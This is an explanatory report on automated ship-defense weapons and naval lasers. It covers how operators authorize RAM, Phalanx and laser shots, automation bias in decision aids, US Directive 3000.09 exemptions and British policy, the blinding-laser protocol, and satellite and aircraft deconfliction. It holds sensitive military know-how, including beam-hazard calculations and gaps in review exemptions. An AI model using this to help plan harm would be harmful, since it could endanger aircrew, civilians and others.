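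#### A real object may still be a friend

The score measures only whether an object exists. A friendly jet returning to its carrier is real and can score as highly as a missile, so its safety depends on the other lines of the statement. In the published example, the identity line reads "unknown," so the system is apparently allowed to fire at an object nobody has identified as hostile.

The friend-or-foe challenge is therefore an important safeguard, but a friendly aircraft's reply may be lost because radio signals sometimes fade over water. Thomas and colleagues describe a strategy for the last moments before an engagement, in which the system sends at least three challenges if time allows, spaced so that a single fade cannot hide every reply. This helps friendly aircraft with working equipment, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or a civilian aircraft without the military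 codes, needs some other protection.

The automatic mode has worked in tests. According to Prengaman and colleagues, the combat system and RAM on the Self-Defense Test Ship engaged supersonic targets fully automatically in the late 1990s, with no crew aboard. These tests are strong evidence that the system can get from detection to launch without people, but weak evidence that the rules would prevent it from firing on friendly aircraft, because a test range normally contains few aircraft that are not targets.

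Much of the public detail is also 25 years old. DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems* reports that Baseline 12, the next software version, makes major changes to engagement doctrine and to how the system schedules weapons. The Navy planned to begin operational testing in fiscal 2027, which started in October 2026. On the older dock landing ships, the Navy had not carried out eight of the nine test events in its 2018 plan for the current version.

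The Navy plans to put the Mk 49 launcher on destroyers, which use Aegis. It has not published Aegis doctrine statements in similar detail, so it is uncertain how much approval the launcher will require there.

### What the operator of a laser does

The fullest public account of a laser crew's work is about LaWS, the laser on USS *Ponce*. According to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Ready to Deploy Laser Weapon Technology*, Phalanx could pass its tracks to the laser, and one officer at a single console could run every function and fire "if commanded." The officer used a flat screen and something like a video-game controller. Navy Times' *Fleet's first laser gun shines in deployed exercises* (2014) reports that Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then head of the Office of Naval Research, said anyone who could use an Xbox could do the job.

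Klunder said that *Ponce*'s captain had the authority to decide whether to fire the laser in combat, and that getting that authority had taken at least a year of negotiation at the Pentagon. The person at the console, then, carried out the captain's order.

The operator also controlled how much harm the beam did. Good Morning America describes a low-power dazzle as a first warning to a boat or aircraft, followed by more power if it kept coming. Once the beam was at full strength, the operator had little time to reconsider. In a Navy video from November 2014, a small ScanEagle drone hit the water two seconds after the laser targeted it.

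ODIN's operator has less to decide because the laser only dazzles sensors. A sailor aims it, according to Rear Admiral Okano, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes. Dazzling a friendly drone by mistake would usually do no lasting harm, so an officer can reasonably approve using ODIN on weaker evidence than a missile launch would require.

A HELIOS operator has the most choices. Tyler Griffin of Lockheed Martin said that once the telescope shows what the object is, "the operator can aim for the UAV optical sensor" or bring down the whole drone.

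While *Preble* was in the shipyard, the Navy and Lockheed were still working out how crews should use the laser, Fabey reports in *Lockheed Martin, US Navy seek to develop operational concepts for ship-board laser*. Griffin said they were asking how to train sailors efficiently and how the laser should work with the ship's other systems. The resulting procedures are not public, so it is unclear which officer approves a shot and whether dazzling a target needs the same approval as destroying it.

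Even less is public about DragonFire's operators, because published accounts of its trials focus on the beam and the targets. Its makers plan for a single operator, who could still need the captain's order to fire, as on *Ponce*.

#### Has a shipboard laser fired without a command?

No public account of LaWS, ODIN, HELIOS or DragonFire describes a shot without an operator's command. The closest is Lockheed's description to TWZ of a laboratory shot under Aegis control. That description establishes which computer sent the firing signal, but not whether a person approved the shot first, since a combat system also controls the launch of a RAM that an officer has approved by hand.

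Later reports are no clearer. UK Defence Journal's *American warship downs drones with laser weapon* quotes a Lockheed statement that calls the test in which HELIOS stopped four drones a "US Navy-operated" demonstration. The phrase suggests that sailors rather than contractors ran the laser, but not how they authorized each shot. HELIOS is part of a combat system that already follows doctrine statements, so engineers could probably extend automatic rules to the laser if the Navy wanted them.

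### Software for choosing weapons and aimpoints

Software already does much of the work around the decision to fire, but its maturity varies from one task to the next.

| Task | Public status |
|---|---|
| Assigning RAM, Phalanx and decoys to targets | In service on US carriers and amphibious ships |
| Operating HELIOS through Aegis | In use on *Preble* |
| Choosing automatically among gun, missile and laser | In development |
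| Holding a beam on a chosen spot | Demonstrated in tests |
| Recognizing a drone and choosing the spot | Research |
| Advising a laser crew | Research and user tests |

The *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* training text treats coordination as the main benefit of the combat system, because it lets a ship use guns, missiles and decoys to their best advantage. Adding a laser increases the number of choices. With a gun, a missile launcher and a laser, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, ways to assign one weapon to each of eight targets, ignoring the order of the shots. A person cannot compare them all during an attack, and a poor choice might waste missiles on drones or assign the laser to a missile it cannot stop.

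The engineering challenges Bath lists for future versions of both Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System include better scheduling of weapons and closer coordination between weapons that destroy a target and those that deceive it. Lockheed was working on the same coordination for HELIOS. Naval News' *U.S. Navy HELIOS laser test underscores greater advancements in Directed Energy Weapons* reports that the Navy has put Aegis software able to run HELIOS on five other destroyers, none of which has the laser. The software could therefore spread through the fleet faster than the laser, but installing it on a ship does not mean that it chooses among weapons without the crew.

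Trackers already hold a laser beam on its aimpoint, but a person still usually chooses the aimpoint. The Layered Laser Defense prototype used artificial intelligence to improve tracking and targeting, but the Navy had no plan to field it. The Naval Postgraduate School's drone-recognition software was also not in service when the school described it.

Even if a person approved every shot, software that chose where to aim the laser could affect whether a drone was dazzled or destroyed. If it always chose the spot that would bring the drone down fastest, it would rarely aim at the camera. The crew would need to choose between dazzling and destroying before the software chose the spot.

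Decision aids go further, because they advise on what to shoot and when. Janes reports that sailors took part in an experiment with a simulated version of Dahlgren's aid for laser crews. The Naval Postgraduate School thesis on drone swarms also relied on simulation. A broader study from the school, *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, evaluates which AI methods suit each step from recognizing a threat to assessing the result. According to the study, crews must take these steps with limited knowledge and little time. None of these three studies or designs includes results from combat.

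### Judging each target or approving a plan

Lasers could give people a larger part in the decision. Besides the telescope's picture of the target, they offer a dazzle, which can serve as a test as well as a warning. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an approaching drone is hostile. Suppose also that 19 out of 20 harmless operators would turn their drone away when its camera went white, but only one in five attackers would. If the drone keeps coming, the chance that it is hostile rises to:

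(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64 percent

If a drone keeps coming after a laser dazzles its camera, the officer has a much better reason to destroy it and has so far done no lasting harm. A missile launcher offers no comparable first step. The test works only if someone is watching the drone's camera feed and can steer the drone. A drone flying a stored route will keep coming whether it is hostile or friendly, so dazzling it reveals nothing about its purpose.

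In a mass attack, an officer cannot test each drone this way, because the laser has only seconds for each one. Software would have to assign each target to the gun, the missiles or the laser, and the officer would approve the plan as a whole. That approval can still be a real decision if the targets have something in common, such as a launch from the same hostile coast. But it is a poor safeguard if a friendly drone is flying among them, since the officer is unlikely to notice one wrong line in a plan for thirty objects.

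Displays on existing ships already favor this kind of supervision. Thomas and colleagues aimed to show operators only important information and to require as little intervention as possible. That makes sense during an attack that lasts under a minute, but it may leave an officer who doubts a recommendation with less evidence to challenge it.

People also tend to accept what software recommends. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully accurate instruments. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. The situation is close to that of an officer who has a few seconds to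 answer a recommendation on the screen, although a simulated flight differs from a naval engagement.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also found that the coded friend-or-foe system had performed poorly. The RAM statement in the published example relies on the same kind of coded challenge.

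The rarity of false recommendations may make the habit worse. If *x* were 10,000 hours, as in the invented example, a ship on a six-month deployment would receive, on average, less than one recommendation to fire at something that was not there. An officer who fought off ten real attacks in that time would learn that the recommendations are nearly always right, and would get almost no practice in refusing one. That record is a good reason to trust the system about whether an object exists, but the officer may trust it just as much about whether the object is hostile, where the evidence is much weaker.

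One aim of the work at Dahlgren is to build operators' trust in the decision aid. More trust is useful only if operators can still tell when the aid is wrong. The engineers report that sailors and software did better together than separately. This is encouraging, because the pair could hardly have beaten the software alone unless the sailors had corrected some of its mistakes. A harder test would be to give crews several wrong recommendations during a simulated swarm, including one to fire on a friendly aircraft, and count how many they refused.

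## Policy, legal and safety rules for automatic fire and for lasers

In the United States, a weapon that selects its own targets normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before the military develops it and again before fielding. Automatic weapons that defend crewed ships are usually exempt from this review. Lasers can qualify for the same exemption as guns and missiles, but they also have their own safety and legal rules, because a beam can injure eyes and continues past the target if it misses.

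### The exemption for ship defense

Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy in which the US Department of Defense also defines its categories of autonomous weapon, requires the review before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. According to AGORA, a database of laws on artificial intelligence, a statute gives the department 30 days to tell Congress about any waiver, the reason for it and how long it will last.

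An automatic weapon that defends a ship needs no senior review if it meets five conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon and can stop it.
- The weapon selects and engages materiel, which means equipment rather than people.
- The crew uses it for local defense.
- Its purpose is to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks."
- The ship has people aboard. The weapon can be on that ship or connected to it by a network.

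Phalanx and SeaRAM meet these conditions when they fire at an incoming missile in automatic mode. A Mk 49 launcher meets them when the combat system fires it under an automatic doctrine statement. None of the conditions concerns the effector, the part of the weapon that acts on the target, so replacing shells with missiles does not by itself require senior review.

Some of the conditions are looser than they sound. The Pentagon's dictionary counts even crewed ships and aircraft as materiel, so automatic fire at a crewed boat can qualify. The directive does not define "local" or "time-critical". A missile that reaches the ship 20 seconds after crossing the radar horizon is clearly time-critical, but a single drone that gives the crew three minutes is less clearly so, and it is not a saturation attack.

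The supervision condition is awkward for missiles. If the crew cannot recall a RAM, the operator can only stop the next launch, even if the first missile is flying toward an airliner. SeaRAM still fits the exemption on an ordinary reading because the operator can halt the system. A laser fits it better because the operator can switch it off while the beam is on the target.

The directive has a separate, broader exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vessels. An operator must still supervise the weapon and the targets must be materiel, but the incoming attack does not have to be time-critical or a saturation attack. An automatic gun could therefore qualify for exemption from review more easily on an uncrewed vessel than on a destroyer, even though there would be no sailors aboard to protect.

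### Dazzlers and destructive lasers

Another provision exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" in line with the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons. The exemption applies even if no operator supervises the weapon and nobody is attacking the ship. A dazzler aimed at a drone's camera fits this description, so the Navy could probably let ODIN dazzle surveillance drones automatically without that review. At present, a sailor aims ODIN.

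The argument that burning through a drone is also non-lethal and non-kinetic is weak, even though a drone has nobody aboard and a laser fires no projectile. The directive's glossary defines neither term, but the Pentagon reserves "non-lethal" for weapons designed to minimize deaths, permanent injury and unwanted damage. A laser built to burn through structures could also kill a boat's crew, and the wreckage of its targets can fall on people.

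A destructive laser can avoid senior review in two other ways. If it can fire only at targets an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. If the Navy added automatic fire, the laser would lose that exemption but could still avoid review by meeting the five conditions for ship defense. The table applies the directive to six cases.

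| Weapon and use | Who or what selects the target | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx or SeaRAM in automatic mode, against a missile | Software, with an operator supervising | Exempt as defense of a crewed ship |
| RAM from a Mk 49 under an automatic rule, against a missile | Software, with an operator supervising | Exempt as defense of a crewed ship |
| Laser that fires only on an operator's order | Operator | Exempt as semi-autonomous |
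| Dazzler that automatically blinds drones' cameras | Software | Exempt as non-lethal force |
| Laser that automatically destroys an attacking swarm | Software, with an operator supervising | Exempt as defense of a crewed ship |
| Laser that automatically destroys lone surveillance drones | Software, with an operator supervising | Probably required |

The last two rows could describe the same laser on the same ship with the same software. They differ only in purpose, because a surveillance drone is watching the ship rather than attacking it. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role rather than how sophisticated the technology is. The directive also requires commanders to get specific approval before using a weapon outside its exemption. A crew that entered a doctrine statement allowing automatic fire at surveillance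 drones could therefore break the policy without changing any equipment.

Exempt weapons must still meet the rest of the directive. They need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators, and their displays must show clearly what the operator must do and what the system will do by itself. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Officials must also record why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

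The testing rule applies no matter how the military buys the weapon. The Navy put SeaRAM on destroyers without operational testing and outside any formal acquisition program. The 2023 text would have required realistic tests of SeaRAM, but not a review by senior officials of the decision to install it.

### The revision that the White House ordered

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without making it public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, so Congress might know of a new version before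 the public does.

The exemptions may therefore have changed, but the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine. The memorandum does not mention ship defense or the exemptions. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI, but also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct them. Operator-supervised ship defense fits both aims, so the Pentagon has little obvious reason to remove that exemption and might widen it.

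Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Retired general Jack Shanahan called the deadline tight in the same report.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste, warning that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, and that an adversary might deliberately provoke such an accident to make an ally close its bases to US forces (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In his letter, he asked what safeguards protect civilians in host nations (Gallego, 2026). The concern applies to the American destroyers based at Rota, in Spain, which carry SeaRAM. An attacker who could trick an automatic mount into firing at a Spanish aircraft might do more harm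 to the US Navy than by hitting a ship with a missile.

### Critics who want clearer definitions

Pentagon policy lets an operator select a "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon. An article in Just Security criticizes this term, using the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. The article recommends that the Pentagon explain how closely a group must stay together.

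Ships face the same difficulty with drones. Suppose an officer approves firing at eight drones flying in formation, and the laser needs 64 seconds to burn all eight. If the drones split up and mix with other aircraft after 20 seconds, the software has to identify the ones the officer approved. It could still carry out the officer's decision if it had tracked each drone continuously. But if it lost the tracks and picked new ones that looked similar, it would be selecting targets itself, and the laser would no longer be semi-autonomous in any useful sense.

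CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues more broadly that people read the definition as covering the drone or munition and overlook the software that directs it. The paper proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons.

When the Mk 49 launcher operates under an automatic doctrine statement, the combat system selects the target and orders the launch, so the RAM missile and the software have to be judged together. Judged alone, the missile looks like an ordinary guided weapon that flies where someone sent it. The existing directive already permits a joint review, since it covers weapon systems and explicitly mentions networked defense. For ships, the proposal would therefore mostly settle an ambiguity. It would make more difference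 once software divides targets among guns, missiles and lasers, because reviewers who examined each weapon separately could miss the program that chooses among them.

### British policy and DragonFire

Britain has no equivalent list of exemptions. The UK Ministry of Defence gave its fullest public statement in a June 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The paper rules out AI-enabled weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement." A person can provide that involvement by supervising in real time or by setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The ministry also wrote that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

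This policy does not require an operator to approve every DragonFire shot. A captain could in principle let the laser fire automatically at drones within a certain sector and height while an operator watched, much as a crew can with the Phalanx guns that Type 45 destroyers already carry. Firing with nobody supervising and no human-set limits would break the policy. Between those cases, much depends on what is "appropriate to the context", a standard the ministry deliberately left flexible.

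A House of Lords committee criticized that flexibility in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, and recommended that the government adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined, arguing that a fixed definition could become outdated or give adversaries something to exploit. A British officer therefore has no checklist like the American one for deciding whether a new automatic mode for DragonFire needs special approval.

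Britain has to review the laser's legality because it is a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its own directive requires legal reviews.

### The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers

A laser can permanently blind people at distances where it could not damage a drone. A 1995 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits the use or transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Britain and the United States are both parties to the protocol.

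Unenhanced vision means sight with the naked eye or with glasses or contact lenses. Permanent blindness means a seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes, that doctors cannot reverse or correct.

The ban does not cover attacks on cameras and seekers because the protocol protects human eyesight, not electronic sensors. The protocol also explicitly exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment. Without this exemption, armies might have had to give up laser rangefinders and target designators, which can injure eyes.

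The protocol allows ODIN to dazzle drones and HELIOS and DragonFire to burn them, because none of these lasers is designed to blind people. It still requires their crews to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid causing permanent blindness.

US policy is stricter in one respect than the protocol, which bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The Department of Defense's *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016) repeats a 1997 order that laser activities must not be designed for, or used to cause, permanent blindness. The US rule therefore also forbids a sailor from deliberately using a lawful anti-drone laser to blind a pilot permanently.

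Automation could make this harder to respect. A lens reflects light back toward its source, so software that looked for such glints to find cameras could also find binoculars that someone was looking through. The exemption for non-lethal force applies only to materiel targets, so it would not cover a dazzler that selected people. An automatic dazzler would therefore need either a way to distinguish a drone from a boat's lookout or a rule against firing at boats and crewed aircraft.

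### How far a missed beam remains dangerous

The Congressional Research Service lists damage to aircraft, satellites and eyesight among the risks of shipboard lasers.

The danger decreases with distance because the beam spreads again after passing its focus. For a beam of diameter *D* that the crew focuses at a range *R*₀, the width at a greater range *R* is roughly:

width = *D* (*R* − *R*₀) / *R*₀

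Suppose a 60-kilowatt beam leaves the ship 30 centimeters wide and is focused on a drone 3 kilometers away. Beyond the drone it widens by about 10 centimeters per kilometer, so it is 90 centimeters wide at 12 kilometers from the ship. If the air absorbs and scatters light at the rate in the earlier example, with an extinction coefficient of 0.1 per kilometer, the beam's intensity there is about 2.8 watts per square centimeter.

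American safety standards allow about 5 milliwatts per square centimeter for a ten-second exposure at a wavelength near 1.06 micrometers, and the beam is more than 500 times that limit. An airliner would cross it in a few thousandths of a second, but even that brief exposure could injure an eye. The light is invisible, so a pilot would not know to look away.

A satellite 500 kilometers away is in much less danger. At that distance the beam is about 50 meters wide. Even without any loss in the air, it delivers only about 3 milliwatts per square centimeter, about 2 percent of the strength of sunlight in orbit, which is too little to heat the satellite noticeably. But if the satellite has a telescope pointing at the ship, the telescope will concentrate the light on its detector, just as a drone's camera does when ODIN dazzles it. A more powerful laser, or one focused farther away, would increase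 the risk.

Sea-skimming missiles present less of a problem. A laser mounted 15 meters above the water has to point slightly downward to hit a missile that is 3 kilometers away and 5 meters above the waves. If it misses, the beam strikes the sea less than 5 kilometers from the ship. It may endanger nearby ships and very low aircraft, but not satellites or higher aircraft. To hit a drone at the same distance but at a height of 300 meters, the beam has to rise at more than 5 degrees, and it continues into the sky. Safety rules therefore restrict lasers most against drones, which are the targets they are best able to destroy.

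### Clearing a laser to fire

The Department of Defense's 2016 instruction sorts US military lasers by the risk they pose to satellites. Category I lasers need no clearance. They include lasers that analysis shows to be harmless and those not aimed above the horizon, so the shot at the sea-skimmer would be exempt. The operator has to notify the responsible command, which in 2016 was US Strategic Command, before using a Category II laser. A Category III laser also requires coordination with that command.

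The Laser Clearinghouse handles these exchanges. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the office can calculate when one will cross a planned line of fire and tell the operator when not to shoot. DEPS's *Laser Deconfliction* (2025), a course description from a professional society for directed-energy specialists, calls this method predictive avoidance and describes it as a critical part of testing.

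The Laser Clearinghouse (2022) records in its reports handbook that "predictive avoidance" was renamed "deconfliction" and that the schedule of laser tests was renamed a schedule of tests and operations. The new names suggest a wider role for the Clearinghouse.

This kind of clearance suits a planned test, in which the laser's position, the target's path and the time of firing are known beforehand, but not a raid in which a ship has about 70 seconds to burn eight drones. The instruction lets the responsible command waive notification and coordination for particular activities over a set period, such as a ship's patrol. It also calls for mobile, decentralized deconfliction software that works quickly enough for military operations, which would let a ship check for satellites itself.

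The instruction refers the fielding of laser weapons for operations to a separate Joint Staff manual. Neither remedy exempts every use of a laser in self-defense. However, US rules of engagement recognize a commander's right and duty to defend the unit against attack. A captain facing a missile would almost certainly fire and report the shot afterward, but would have no comparable reason to skip clearance for a drone that is only watching the ship.

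Aircraft need a different method because they can change course at any time. On test ranges, the military closes the airspace, issues notices to pilots and watches for intruders by eye and radar. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration also reviews proposals for outdoor laser use and can object to them. A warship on patrol usually cannot close the airspace around it, so it relies on its own radars, on aircraft transponders and on tracks from other ships.

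### Software that stops a laser from firing

An automatic firing inhibit prevents a weapon from firing in a dangerous direction. Naval guns have long had simple ones that stop them from hitting their own ship. SeaRAM on a destroyer similarly needs coordination with Aegis, because it might otherwise fire while a larger missile is rising past it. A laser's inhibit has to cover a much greater distance. Throughout the dwell, it would compare the line of the beam with the ship's structure, every nearby aircraft and friendly vessel, and the predicted positions of satellites, and it would cut the power if something was about to enter the beam.

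The effect on a ship's defense depends on how large the protected zones are. Suppose the software blocks any shot that would pass within half a degree of a satellite, and 500 protected satellites are spread evenly across the sky above the horizon. Each zone covers about 0.79 square degrees of the roughly 20,600 above the horizon, so together the zones block nearly 2 percent of the sky at any moment. If eight drones arrive from different directions above the horizon, the chance that at least one is in a protected zone at a given moment is about 14 percent.

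The delay would usually be short. A satellite in low orbit crosses a zone one degree wide in several seconds or less, and the laser can burn another drone in the meantime. But a geostationary satellite stays at the same point in the sky, so its zone stays closed. Aircraft could close much larger areas, since the software would need a wide margin to allow for turns.

An inhibit should also require less evidence than automatic fire. The Ship Self-Defense System waits for a high track score before launching a missile, to avoid attacking a stray echo. Even a weak track should inhibit the laser, because it might be an airliner. Near a cluttered coast, however, false tracks could repeatedly stop the laser from firing at real drones.

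Adding software that can only withhold fire does not make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because the software does not select or engage targets. A laser with such software could be more automated than Phalanx in this respect and still need an operator's order for every shot. Unless the system had an override, the software could prevent a shot the operator had ordered.

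Current Pentagon policy favors speed in approving weapons against drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials in September to treat delays in counter-drone approvals, including safety reviews, as operational risks. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November version of the order, which requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction."

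The September order mainly concerns bases and other sites in the United States, and nothing in Vincent's reports suggests that it changes the rules for a warship's laser. But the same pressure could lead a navy to shrink the protected zones or make the override easier to use. A captain has good reason to override a satellite warning when a missile is seconds from impact, but waiting a few seconds for the satellite to pass adds almost no risk when the target is a single surveillance drone.
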